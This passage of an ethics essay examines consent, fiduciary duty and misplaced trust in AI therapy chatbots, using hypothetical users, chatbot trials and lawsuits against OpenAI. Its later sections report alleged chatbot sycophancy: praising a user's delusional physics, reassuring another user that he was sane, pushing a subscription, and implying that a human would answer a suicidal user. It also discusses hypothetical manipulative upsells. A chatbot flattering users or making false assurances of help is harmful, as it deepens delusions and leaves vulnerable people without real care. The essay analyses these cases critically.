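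Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act instead forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for paperwork but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients. Jane's therapist would therefore probably break the law by giving her the chatbot, even though she explained it honestly and Jane agreed. The Act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so a company that sells directly to users still has a reason to avoid calling its product therapy.

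The Illinois law also has the strictest definition of consent among these statutes. It applies when a licensed professional wants to use AI to help with a session that is recorded or transcribed. The client must agree specifically and in writing, and can withdraw her agreement. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count, and neither does an agreement obtained by deception. If the same definition applied to Denise's company, the company couldn't rely on the box she ticked without reading the terms. But the definition wouldn't require anyone to ask her what she believed about the service.

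## Patient, research subject or customer: which standard of consent applies

Human therapists don't usually check that their clients understand the service either. A man can start therapy without reading the form or knowing what cognitive restructuring is, and correctly assume that his therapist will keep his secrets and put him first. Few people would call his consent invalid. Denise knows about as much as he does, but she is wrong to assume the same of a chatbot.

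### What a loyal doctor makes unnecessary

Steven Joffe, who led the survey of confused cancer patients, and Robert Truog argued in 2010 that consent to medical care depends on the doctor being a fiduciary, someone the law holds to the highest standard of conduct. CBHD's *The physician patient relationship moral agency in balance*, an article from a Christian bioethics centre, summarizes their view. A doctor acting as the patient's agent works under a general authorization, while one acting as an adviser informs and guides the patient but needs specific consent to act. Joffe and Truog think that every meeting between doctor and patient involves both roles to some degree. The patient mainly decides the goals of care, and the doctor normally chooses how to achieve them.

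Suppose a client tells her therapist that she wants to sleep through the night and stop avoiding her friends. The therapist can start with a sleep diary and move on to thought exercises without explaining every alternative. The client would need years of training to check these choices, but she can leave them to the therapist, who has to act in her interest.

There are limits to what a patient can leave to someone else. CBHD objects that patients often care about the method as well as the goal, as with contraception, where several methods would work and the choice is largely the patient's. A therapist who wants a client to relive an assault should ask her first, even if reliving it is the best treatment.

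The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different difficulty, which is that if doctors must seek informed consent partly because they are fiduciaries, who owe their patients loyalty, then consent to care should meet a stricter standard than consent to research. But loyalty can require more of the doctor without requiring the patient to understand more. A loyal doctor should explain patiently and volunteer information a stranger might withhold. If the patient understands only half of it, his consent can still be valid, because the doctor must look after him anyway.

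Jansen concedes that physicians can be incompetent and can have interests that conflict with their patients', and the Stanford Encyclopedia says that many clinicians mainly want to make money. Even when a therapist is greedy, her duty to her client gives the client grounds for complaint that a shop's customer wouldn't have.

### Ellen signs without reading

A researcher can't promise a participant the same loyalty. In Relias Media's *Researchers and physicians have different obligations to patients*, Morreim compares a fiduciary to a trustee who manages a fund for its beneficiary. If an investigator's first duty were to the participant, she would have to change the protocol whenever it went against his interests. Morreim thinks researchers' duties are as strong as a fiduciary's, but of a different kind. Miller and Weijer (2006) take the opposing view in *Fiduciary Obligation in Clinical Research*,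 arguing that fiduciary law provides a strong foundation for a physician-researcher's duty of care. (This is not the Miller who wrote with Wertheimer.) Even if they are right, the participant needs to know that a protocol limits what the researcher can do for him.

Jansen's two models of consent rest on this difference. In her example of ordinary care, a patient named Ellen has a fair opportunity to learn about a routine procedure but doesn't want to, and signs the consent form without reading it. Jansen thinks this is good enough for the procedure, though it wouldn't be for a trial. She says it might be more apt to call Ellen's consent morally transformative than informed, meaning that it makes the procedure permissible even though Ellen knows little about it.

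Jansen connects the stricter standard for research with exploitation, which she defines as playing on someone's weakness or vulnerability to get them to serve your ends. Even a researcher who does this to find a treatment for cancer is exploiting participants. Ellen's doctor normally gains nothing from her ignorance, but a researcher might, because people who don't realize that a biopsy is only for data are easier to recruit. Participants therefore need to understand what they are agreeing to in order to protect themselves, whereas Ellen can rely on her doctor.

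But not all research sets the two sides against each other. *A Puzzle about Consent in Research and in Practice* (Chwang, 2010) considers two intravenous fluids for mild dehydration, normal saline and lactated Ringer's solution, which work equally well as far as anyone knows. A doctor may use whichever is nearer without mentioning the other. A researcher comparing the two must tell patients about both and explain that the choice is random. Chwang argues that, with certain qualifications, the researcher should be allowed to disclose as little as the doctor, because a fact needs disclosing only if it might affect the patient's decision.

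He is right that the random choice between the bags hardly matters. Some patients might still refuse to be in any study, so the study's existence matters to them. But if the stricter standard is meant to prevent exploitation, whether it applies should depend on how much the researcher's interests conflict with the patient's, and in this trial they barely do. The same is true when Denise's company compares two standard wordings of an exercise, but its interests conflict with hers much more when it tests whether flattery keeps her subscribed.

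Jansen also considers the objection that care and research are now too intertwined for separate models. The two have long been mixed. The 1964 and 1975 versions of the Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of research ethics, had separate guidelines for research combined with professional care. A single chatbot reply can comfort Denise and supply data for a test. Still, she can agree to the exercise without agreeing to the test, so we can hold the company to a different standard for each.

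### Why customers can know so little

Consent requirements are looser for sellers than for doctors or researchers. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that in most commercial transactions, the law doesn't require sellers to disclose everything relevant or check that the buyer has understood it. The entry suggests that fairness, or the right to be spared exhausting disclosures, may matter more in commerce than autonomous decision-making.

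A customer can manage with less understanding than a patient or research subject, even though she has no fiduciary or ethics committee to protect her. This is partly because she knows that she is a customer. Someone buying a used car assumes that the dealer wants to get rid of it, so she has a mechanic look at it, compares prices and doesn't take the dealer's enthusiasm too seriously. If he lies to her about the mileage, she may be able to get her money back under consumer law.

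The law gives less protection to someone who confides in a chatbot. A court can order a refund of Denise's $15, but it can't make an employee forget what he read about her divorce. Being careful about what she shared would have protected her better, but she thought she was in therapy, so she wasn't careful.

### The mismatch

The case against the company can now take a form that doesn't require everyone to understand everything:

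1. A patient can validly consent to things she barely understands because her clinician has to look after her interests.
2. A customer can do so because she knows that she has to look after them herself.
3. A user who wrongly believes she is a patient leaves her interests to the provider, which has only a seller's duties.
4. So neither the patient's protection nor the customer's caution can make up for what she doesn't understand.

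Suppose that in Denise's third month, the chatbot suggests a $25 plan with longer daily exercises. If a salesman had suggested it, she would have asked herself whether she needed it. Instead she takes the suggestion as clinical advice and upgrades. She thinks the company has considered whether the plan is good for her, but nobody has, and the company didn't have to.

The premises are plausible, but they don't show that all of Denise's consent is void. She knows what her nightly exercises involve, so her consent to them would be valid even if the company were disloyal. The mismatch matters for what she accepted without understanding it, such as the reuse of her conversations. Ellen can sign papers she hasn't read because her doctor has to make sure they contain nothing against her interests, but nobody did that for Denise.

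Denise's recovery doesn't help the company. It shows that the exercises were worth doing, but not that anyone looked after her interests in the terms of service. A woman who leaves her front door unlocked because she wrongly thinks her building has a porter is unprotected even if nothing is stolen.

The upgrade is a harder case, because Denise knew the price and what she would get for it. *The Social Value Misconception and the Ethics of Enrollment* (Bromwich, 2025) distinguishes mistakes that invalidate consent from those that only lead to a poor decision. It is about people who join a trial because of false beliefs about how much it will help others.

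One of Bromwich's examples is HIV researchers' use of the word "cure" for early trials of high-risk interventions. The trials tested safety and had no prospect of directly curing participants or of producing a cure soon. People could reasonably think that researchers wouldn't talk about a cure unless they expected one, so she calls the language deceptive. If it controlled someone's decision to enrol, that person's consent is invalid.

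She contrasts this with the case of Alan Wertheimer, who joined a leukaemia study partly to help others. The study ended early because it recruited too few people, and nobody had warned him that this could happen. Wertheimer later argued that researchers should disclose this risk. Bromwich replies that researchers don't routinely disclose it, so those running his study had good reason to think that most participants wouldn't expect to be told. His consent may well have been valid even if not knowing made his decision worse.

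By this reasoning, Denise's consent to the upgrade depends on how the company presented it. If the chatbot called it "the next stage of your treatment", the company was using a clinician's language to sell something, much as the HIV researchers used the language of cure. Her consent is then invalid if she would otherwise have refused. But if the plan appeared in a box marked "Offer", with the price beside it, and Denise assumed without prompting that someone had chosen it for her, she made a poor decision but her consent is valid. That seems right, provided the company doesn't know that she read the offer this way.

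If what people can reasonably expect to hear depends on what is routinely disclosed, though, as Wertheimer's case implies, chatbot companies could all keep quiet about their lack of duties, and users would soon have no reasonable expectation of being told. But as long as a chatbot behaves like a therapist, its users can still reasonably expect candour, whatever the rest of the industry does.

No single standard covers everything that Denise's company does. The customer standard is good enough for a clearly displayed monthly price, but the research subject standard fits better for tests and the reuse of what she confides. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that the need for robust consent tends to grow with the risk and impact of an intervention, and when the practitioner is "more conflicted and unsupervised", as Denise's company is.

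The company can't use the relaxed consent standard for patients unless it takes on a clinician's duties. Jane can rely on her therapist much as Ellen relies on her doctor, but she can't rely on the chatbot's maker in the same way.

### When the consent is valid and the trust is misplaced

Now suppose the company starts asking Denise separately about training and tests, tells her plainly that it doesn't have to put her first, and checks that she has understood. She answers every question correctly and agrees to all of it, but still trusts the chatbot as she would a therapist. People often do this. A man may know that his financial adviser earns commission and still believe that she wouldn't put it ahead of his interests.

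*Beyond informed consent* (de Melo-Martín and Ho, 2008), a paper on medical research, argues that the usual focus on understanding may be too narrow to explain why the therapeutic misconception matters. De Melo-Martín and Ho think we should also worry about misplaced trust and its exploitation, though they still consider the concern about consent important. Their argument gives us a reason to worry about the reformed company's Denise, even though she would pass any test of understanding.

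She is probably not unusual. In a commentary printed beside Bromwich's, Angela Ballantyne says that many research participants don't fully read, understand or remember the information researchers give them, and that trust in particular clinicians, researchers or institutions seems to strongly influence their decisions. A clearer consent form won't do much for people who decide based on trust.

Valid consent doesn't rule out exploitation. Jansen's definition requires only that someone plays on another person's weakness for his own ends, which he can do even if she knows exactly what she is agreeing to. Suppose the company notices that Denise writes most on Sunday nights, when her children are with their father, and sends her an offer for an annual plan at nine on a Sunday night. She understands the offer and could refuse it, but the company is using her loneliness to make a sale.

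The definition may be too broad to show by itself that this is wrong. A locksmith also makes money from people in a vulnerable position, which is fine if he charges his normal price. The Sunday offer is worse because the company knows about Denise's loneliness only from what she told its chatbot in confidence.

A company that doesn't deserve its users' trust faces a problem similar to one in biobank research. Doctors recruit patients for this research, and patients' trust in their doctors may make this too easy. In an article described on Uppsala University's Ethics Blog, Linus Johnsson and colleagues argue that being trusted implies a duty to compensate for mistaken trust, rather than dismissing such trust as naive. For example, if patients mistakenly trust a doctor who knows little about biobanks, she can learn about them or tell her patients that she doesn't know.

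Denise's company has a similar choice. If she trusts the chatbot's advice on whether to continue, the company could let clinicians write that advice without regard to revenue, or stop the chatbot from giving it and tell her to ask her doctor.

The company might answer that a doctor has accepted her patients' trust, while it has only sold a subscription. This is partly right, because we don't acquire duties whenever a stranger decides to rely on us. Suppose a woman on a train falls asleep next to her open handbag, trusting the man opposite. He never agreed to guard it, so he may get off at his stop, though he may not take her purse. If he had told her to go to sleep because he would keep an eye on things, he should at least wake her before he leaves. A chatbot that tells Denise she can share anything with it is much more like the man who made the offer.

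So even though Denise's consent is valid, the company shouldn't use her trust against her. This duty is weaker than a therapist's, since the company may perhaps keep billing her after she has recovered. But it shouldn't have the chatbot warn her that stopping now would be risky when the company has no reason to think so. She would believe the warning because of what she has told the chatbot, and the company would be counting on that.

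Even a trustworthy company would still need to ask permission, however. If it had perfect security and the kindest motives but trained a model on Denise's conversations without her consent, it would wrong her, even if she never found out. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point against basing consent entirely on the need to preserve public trust: a violation that the public could never discover still seems wrong, and it wrongs the patient, not just those who would suffer if trust declined.

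Bromwich says that researchers have a separate duty to help people make good decisions, limited by how much time and resources it can reasonably demand. If chatbot companies have even a weak version of this duty, the limit will rarely excuse them. For example, Denise's chatbot company could show her a graph of her mood over the past six months and ask whether she still needs the $25 plan. The main cost would be lost revenue from subscribers who said no.

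## Whether users benefit, and whether the benefit depends on the belief

Denise's mood graph could climb for six months, and she still couldn't tell from it how much the chatbot had helped. Depression often lifts with time, and she has also had six months to get used to being divorced. The company might cite Sreenivasan's condition on benefit and point to her recovery to defend her consent, but it would first have to show that the chatbot helped. The best evidence comes from trials that compare people who use a chatbot with similar people who don't.

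### What the trials found

The first randomized trial of a generative therapy chatbot appeared in March 2025. A generative chatbot composes its own replies, while older ones such as Woebot mostly followed scripts. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College recruited 210 US adults who had depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 participants unlimited access to the chatbot Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by 51% on average among users with depression, and quotes Jacobson comparing the results to "gold-standard cognitive therapy".

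But the 51% includes improvement that would have happened anyway. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the trial, gives both groups' scores on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that rates depression from 0 to 27. After eight weeks, Therabot users' scores had dropped by an average of 7.9 points, and scores in the waiting-list group by 4.2. So more than half of the users' improvement probably had nothing to do with Therabot. The remaining 3.7 points are still a good result, but everyone knew whether they had the chatbot, so some of the difference may come from hope in one group and disappointment in the other. The comparison with cognitive therapy is weaker because the researchers didn't assign anyone to a therapist.

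A larger trial did include human therapy. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Anxiety among Kai's users fell from 7.2 to 6.3 on a 21-point scale, while it rose by more than a point in both other groups. Kai's users also finished with depression scores about two points lower than those of the waiting-list group. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress improved no more with Kai than without it.

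Kai's advantage over group therapy means less than it seems to, because group therapy did not reduce anxiety in this trial. Vidal's *Bénéfices d'une IA conversationnelle sur les symptômes anxieux et le bienêtre d'étudiants*, a French report on what appears to be the same trial, says that each weekly 90-minute group session had about twenty students. It also says that the difference in depression was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

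Other results are mixed. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* reports a trial in young adults in which neither an AI nor peer counsellors did clearly better than no treatment. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, reports that a chatbot did not help around pregnancy and birth. A meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, pooled ten studies of depression and found an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to moderate. It found no effect in eight studies of anxiety. In the Kai trial, by contrast, anxiety improved most, so the evidence does not show which symptoms chatbots treat best.

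Results also vary widely between users. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 adults who used a chatbot made by Slingshot AI, the company where Hull works. Average depression and anxiety scores fell substantially in ten weeks, but the researchers classed 57% of the users as non-responding. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the others would have recovered without the chatbot.

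A purpose-built chatbot may well help someone like Denise, at least for a few months. The evidence doesn't show that it helped her, and the Kai trial, like many of the studies Kabrel looked at, excluded severely ill people.

### Who was watching the conversations

Staff read Therabot's replies after it sent them. Across 106 users, they stepped in 15 times over safety and 13 times to correct something inappropriate. If someone mentioned suicide, Therabot showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line, and the research team was ready to contact the person directly. In the Kai trial, software flagged signs of acute distress for licensed clinicians, who could then act.

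A trial participant who believed that someone would act if she wrote that she wanted to die would have been largely right. Denise believes the same about a product that nobody monitors. The trials show how people do when this belief is true, so they can't show how safe it is to hold when it's false. Heinz himself said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". A company that cites Therabot to advertise an unsupervised app repeats the efficacy overflow argument, with Therabot's good results in place of CBT's.

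The participants seem to have known they were using software. Jacobson thought people felt comfortable "talking to a bot because it won't judge them", though he was surprised that they almost treated it like a friend. They rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate their bond with a therapist. But the researchers measured only symptoms, the bond, satisfaction and use, so we can't tell which participants thought Therabot had a therapist's duties.

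### ChatGPT and companion chatbots

Most people who confide in a chatbot don't use Therabot or Kai. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few trials to include an ordinary assistant. The researchers randomly assigned 147 adults to use ChatGPT, a purpose-built therapy app called ChatMind, or no chatbot. The ChatGPT group had to talk to it about whatever was bothering them for at least ten minutes, three times a week, for three weeks.

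Both chatbots reduced depression by about 2.5 points more than no chatbot did, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two. This is limited evidence that ChatGPT helps. The gain falls short of the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues treat as the smallest change that matters to a patient. The researchers also hadn't planned the comparison between ChatGPT and no chatbot in advance, and more than a third of the participants didn't complete the final survey. None of the participants was in psychiatric treatment, and the researchers describe them as a non-clinical group. The study tested only nine short conversations, so its results may not apply to people who type to ChatGPT for hours every night.

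Participants in the trial knew which product they had, and the researchers asked the ChatGPT group to talk to it as if it were an AI therapy chatbot. They could pretend it was one without believing it. If their improvement was real, they improved while knowing they were using ChatGPT.

A smaller trial suggests that a purpose-built chatbot may at least help people stick with a programme better than a general-purpose one. In *GenAI-DBT* (2026), 45 university students practised mindfulness with a specialized chatbot, a general-purpose one or a web page. They kept to the programme in 71% of weeks with the specialized chatbot, 53% with the web page and 42% with the general-purpose chatbot. Each group had about 15 students, so these figures could easily change in a bigger trial. The researchers say their findings don't establish clinical efficacy.

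None of these trials tested a companion chatbot. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) quotes Heinz and his colleagues as writing that existing companions, though engaging, "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms". So a company that sells a simulated girlfriend can't use Therabot's results as evidence for its own product, even if its customers say it is better than therapy.

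### Would it work as well if she knew?

If Denise's chatbot did help her, the company might argue that it worked only because she mistook it for therapy, much as a sugar pill seems to work only if the patient thinks it's medicine.

In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) assigned 263 Swedish adults to versions of a nine-week online course or to a waiting list. Some got written feedback on their homework from a human therapist and some from an AI, whose messages a psychologist checked before sending. To vary what patients believed, the researchers told half of each feedback group the truth about who was writing and lied to the other half. Everyone had agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead them about parts of the treatment.

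Before the course began, 74% of the people who answered the question thought human feedback was more credible than AI feedback. Yet being told that a human rather than an AI was writing to them made no detectable difference to participants' social anxiety, with the two groups less than one point apart on a 68-point scale. Those told it was a human didn't report a stronger bond with the writer either. Afterwards, only about a fifth of participants wanted to know who had really written to them.

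This evidence is weaker than it looks. The trial stopped early, with 263 people instead of the planned 480, and could have missed a true difference of four or five points. The lie also wasn't very convincing. Asked at the end to rate the source from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human), people who had been told "human" gave an average of 46.5, so most were presumably unsure. And people who got feedback did no better than people who did the course alone. If the feedback added nothing, there was little benefit for a false belief about its author to change.

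Hlynsson and colleagues also cite a drug study that points the other way. Researchers gave patients with social anxiety the antidepressant escitalopram, but told some of them that it was an active placebo, a pill that produces side effects without treating the illness. These patients responded less than a third as often as those who knew what they were taking. Expectations can matter a great deal, but the patients who did well correctly expected an effective drug to help them.

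The belief that a chatbot cares is different, because for most products there is little reason to think it true. In 2023 Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had people talk to the same chatbot after telling them that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. People who thought it cared rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. These are opinions after a short conversation, and they don't show whether the chatbot helped. Still, a person who trusts it may tell it more and come back more often. In the Kai trial, people who sent more messages improved more, although people who are getting better may be more inclined to keep writing. This is probably the best argument that some of the benefit depends on a false belief, but nobody has tested its several steps together.

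Knowing that a chatbot isn't a person can also make it more useful, by helping people open up. Kuta and colleagues cite research in which people who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being judged, and more willing to show sadness, than people who believed a human was operating it. A woman who is ashamed of an affair might describe it to a program but not to a psychologist.

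We need to ask which of the chatbot's benefits Denise would still get if she knew the facts. The exercises would still teach her to question gloomy thoughts. She would probably still expect to get better, since the company could truthfully tell her that people with mild depression often improve with a program like this. But she would lose the comfort of thinking, at midnight, that someone would ring her if things got bad. That comfort is real and may help her sleep. It's also the benefit most likely to hurt her, because no one will call, and while she counts on it she may put off telling her sister how she feels.

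Nobody has measured how large these parts are. Hlynsson and colleagues varied only whether people believed a human was writing, and Denise doesn't believe that. In a trial that fitted her case, researchers would give everyone the same chatbot. They would tell a random half, clearly and more than once, that nobody will ring, that the law doesn't protect their words as it would in a psychologist's office, and that the company doesn't have to put them first. After three months, they could compare how the two halves were doing and how many in each had looked for other help.

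### Evidence of harm

Much has been written about the harm chatbots might do, but little of it measures how often that harm occurs. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) surveyed the literature in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), they found 119 relevant papers and 22 types of harm, but conceded that the frequency and effects of problems such as sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever the user says) remain unclear.

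Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe how a chatbot's agreement could make a user's illness worse. For example, a man says his colleagues are plotting against him. The chatbot takes the idea seriously, which makes him surer of it, so his next message is more suspicious, and the chatbot adapts to that message too. The researchers simulated 300 such conversations, with one copy of a language model playing the user and another the chatbot, and paranoia in each copy's messages increased paranoia in the other's. No people took part, so the simulation doesn't show how a patient would respond. Two of the researchers, who work in British mental health clinics, say they have seen similar dynamics in people with emerging psychosis and mania.

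In two studies by OpenAI and MIT, heavy chatbot use went together with more loneliness and emotional dependence. But in the Kai trial, the loneliest students spent about twice as long with the chatbot as the least lonely, and their anxiety fell more. These findings could both be true, since Kai's exercises drew students' attention to the people in their lives and clinicians supported it. Lonely people may also talk to chatbots more, in which case the loneliness came before the heavy use.

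The most serious claims come from seven lawsuits that two legal organizations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed against OpenAI in California in 2025. The suits concern harm to ChatGPT users aged between 17 and 48. Four concern people who died by suicide. The other three concern delusions or psychosis, with alleged losses that included money, reputation and, in two cases, liberty during psychiatric care. *Fatal deception* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) discusses all seven. The claims in the complaints are allegations, and no court had ruled on any of them when the paper was published in March 2026.

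Bélisle-Pipon, who co-wrote the 2023 paper about Jane, reads the lawsuits as cases of the therapeutic misconception. He argues that ChatGPT's warmth, memory and readiness to agree led users to think it understood and cared about them, although it had no duty of care, and that some of them withdrew from people who could have helped. He calls the filings a "grim substantiation" of what he and Khawaja had predicted. But he also says that all seven filings cite their paper. The lawyers therefore knew the theory when they described what happened, so the match between their descriptions and the theory is poor evidence that the theory is right. The chat logs quoted in the complaints are better evidence, although the lawyers chose which parts to quote.

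### Did the belief cause the harm?

To blame the false belief, we would have to show that talking to ChatGPT contributed to the harm, and that it did so because the user was wrong about what he was talking to.

It is hard to show from a list of tragedies that chatbots cause harm. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients at a German clinic, cites OpenAI data that over a million ChatGPT users show signs of severe distress. Among so many people in trouble, some would come to harm even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. Distress can also make someone talk to a chatbot more, which would make the chatbot look like the cause. Dohnány and colleagues accept that causes are difficult to infer from such reports. OpenAI could still be at fault in a particular case, where a court can look at what the chatbot said and what the person did next.

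The complaints differ on the second question. Jacob Irwin, who is autistic, allegedly came to believe that he had invented a way to travel faster than light, and ChatGPT allegedly called his theories "groundbreaking". He later spent 63 days in hospital. If that is what happened, the praise harmed him. Nothing in Bélisle-Pipon's account suggests that Irwin thought ChatGPT was a therapist, and a notice saying "This is not therapy" would not have helped him judge whether his physics was any good.

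Allan Brooks's case is closer. He allegedly asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether he sounded delusional, and it reassured him. Relying on it to judge his sanity was a serious mistake, but mainly one about its competence, which makes it a misestimation in Horng and Grady's terms. Dohnány and colleagues mention a study in which people changed their minds more when they thought a chatbot was intelligent than when they thought it was conscious. The study used general knowledge questions, so it may not apply to delusions, but it suggests that overrating a chatbot's judgment could be more dangerous than believing it cares. Brooks also alleges in his complaint that ChatGPT urged him to buy a subscription so that they could "collaborate almost like lab partners". Denise's invented upgrade, which she took for clinical advice, is similar.

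In one of the suicide cases, the false belief might have done harm by itself. According to the complaint, Joshua Enneking, 26, asked ChatGPT what would lead it to alert a human being. It allegedly gave him an answer, and he then wrote what he believed would bring someone, but nobody came. If this is true, ChatGPT had given him a belief very like Denise's, and he was relying on it when he needed help most. But we can't know whether he would have turned to somebody else if ChatGPT had told him that no one would come.

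Bélisle-Pipon's definition of the misconception is broad enough to cover all three men, but it groups together cases that need different remedies. Preventing another case like Irwin's would require making the chatbot agree with users less readily, and correcting the belief that it is therapy would do little. Enneking's allegation is about a false promise of help, so only a correction about that promise would have been useful.

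### Ruth and Maria

A chatbot can be good for one person and bad for another even when it says the same things to both. In a hypothetical case, Ruth and Maria both have a PHQ-9 score of 15, which means fairly serious depression. Both use Denise's chatbot for three months, think of it as their therapist and end up with a score of 10.

Ruth has no other care. The nearest clinic has a year-long waiting list, and without treatment her score would have fallen to 13. Maria was also on a waiting list, but in her first week with the chatbot a therapist called to offer her a weekly appointment. Maria declined, saying she already had someone. With the therapist, her score would have fallen to 7.

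| | Ruth | Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the start | 15 | 15 |
| Score after three months with the chatbot | 10 | 10 |
| What she would otherwise have had | No care | A therapist |
| Score she would then have reached | 13 | 7 |
| Difference the chatbot made | 3 points better | 3 points worse |

In the company's records, Ruth and Maria each improved by five points, and both might give the app five stars. We have to ask what else each could have done to see that the app helped Ruth but left Maria worse off than an alternative would have.

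Suppose that out of 1,000 subscribers, 100 are like Maria and the rest are like Ruth. The 900 gain 2,700 points between them and the 100 lose 300, so the average subscriber is 2.4 points better off. The company could truthfully say that its product does more good than harm, as long as fewer than half of its subscribers were like Maria. That might be a good reason to keep the chatbot on the market, but other people's recovery can't make up for what Maria didn't understand when she made her own decision.

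Whether the belief is to blame depends on why Maria turned the therapist down. If she had known everything and still preferred a $15-a-month app to a bus ride every Tuesday, she would have knowingly given up the three points. In this example, she refused because she thought the app already gave her the same thing. On Dougherty's account, a person has to understand the main alternative to what she agrees to, and Maria didn't see that there was one. Ruth has the same false belief, but it didn't lead her to overlook a better treatment.

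The trials mostly compare a chatbot with a waiting list, so they can estimate Ruth's gain but are poorly suited to detecting Maria's loss. Shoshani and colleagues excluded students who were already in psychotherapy, Kuta and colleagues excluded people in psychiatric treatment, and almost three-quarters of Therabot's users were getting no other treatment when they joined. To find people like Maria, researchers would have to follow patients whom a therapist has offered to treat and ask those who decline what they think they already have.

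## Whether correcting the belief can do harm

If Maria's app had told her in the first week that it couldn't replace a therapist, she might have accepted the appointment and recovered further. Ruth had no appointment to accept, and the same message might only have made her feel more alone. In early 2026, researchers took opposite sides on this risk in two opinion papers.

### Interrupting the bond or leaving it alone

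Bélisle-Pipon wants more done to correct the belief. In his article on the lawsuits against OpenAI, he recommends persistent, visible disclaimers about what a chatbot is, and restrictions on words like "coach" and "confidant" in marketing. In high-risk conversations, he would have the chatbot disrupt the digital therapeutic alliance by stating "I am an AI, not a human" and refusing to validate what the user says. He expects this to prevent emotional dependency and stop chatbots from reinforcing delusions.

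Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, think regular reminders that a chatbot isn't human may fail or backfire. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* gives their reasons. People who grow attached to chatbots usually know they aren't human, so they learn nothing new from a reminder. Many people confide in a chatbot because it can't tease them or gossip, so a reminder might even lead them to confide more, which would make them feel closer to it. An isolated person might also feel lonelier when told again that her only confidant isn't human. In the most extreme cases, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear, a suicidal user might try to end their life to "join" the chatbot.

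Neither paper tested a reminder. Bélisle-Pipon relies on unproven allegations. He recommends disclaimers even though he concedes that users easily ignore them, but he combines them with other measures, including limits on use and human professionals who take over in a crisis.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo have more research to support them, but most of it is indirect. In an interview in Kokal (2026), *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, Laestadius describes their earlier study of people who used Replika, a companion chatbot that its maker advertises as AI. Users reported forming long friendships and romances with it while fully aware that it was AI, so knowing this doesn't prevent attachment. But this doesn't show that reminders have no effect, because people who lost interest whenever they remembered that Replika was a program were less likely to form a long relationship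 with it.

Their evidence of distress has a similar gap. Campos-Castillo cites research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which users feel supported by a chatbot and sad that it isn't human. That sadness can arise without an official reminder, so we can't tell from this research how much a reminder would add. As for the fear that someone might try to join a chatbot, one young person who died by suicide had expressed this wish in a final message. Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, also reports that two teenagers who died had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. Campos-Castillo says it is unclear whether that interest led to risky chatbot use or whether other troubles led to both. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a reminder triggered any of these deaths.

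The claim that reminders tell users nothing new is also in tension with the claim that they could do serious harm. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo can answer that people know many things they aren't thinking about. A widow knows that her husband is dead, but a letter addressed to him may still hurt her. If a reminder can bring a painful fact to mind, though, it might also make some users a little less attached. We would have to test reminders to find out which effect is larger.

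Their most relevant evidence against Bélisle-Pipon's plan is that some Replika users described feeling suicidal after their chatbot behaved unexpectedly. If a companion that has called a man "darling" for months suddenly announces on his worst night that it is an AI and stops comforting him, he might well feel the same kind of shock. A small line at the top of the screen, which he has seen every day, probably wouldn't shock him like this.

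The two sides agree on more than their proposals suggest. Laestadius says that a chatbot should never lie about what it is, and would ban marketing that leaves this ambiguous. Bélisle-Pipon notes that good therapists validate a patient's emotions while challenging distorted thoughts. A chatbot could do both when it interrupts, correcting a dangerous belief without withdrawing all comfort. If a man writes that his family would be better off without him, it could say that he sounds exhausted, that it doesn't accept what he says about his family, that it is a program that can't phone anyone, and that he should ring a crisis line now.

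### What the usual reminder leaves out

State laws mostly require reminders that a chatbot is not human, which would not correct Denise's mistakes about confidentiality, the company's duties and the phone call. New York's required wording adds that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", which is more useful because, as Laestadius notes, people can know something isn't human and still feel that it is a bit sentient. But users still can't learn from this wording who can read their messages.

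The usual reminder, "You are not talking to a human", could even mislead her about this, because it can sound like a promise that no human will see the conversation. Users who review mental-health apps often say they like confiding in something that doesn't judge them, according to *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps*. One called their app a "no judgement zone". If a reminder reassures such a user that she is alone with a machine, she may confide more while knowing less about the risk. Campos-Castillo herself notes that companion platforms don't have the legal confidentiality of a therapist.

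A company could instead write, "Our staff can read this conversation, and the law doesn't protect it as it would in a therapist's office." Some users would then confide less. That may be a loss to them, but they would be deciding for themselves what to risk.

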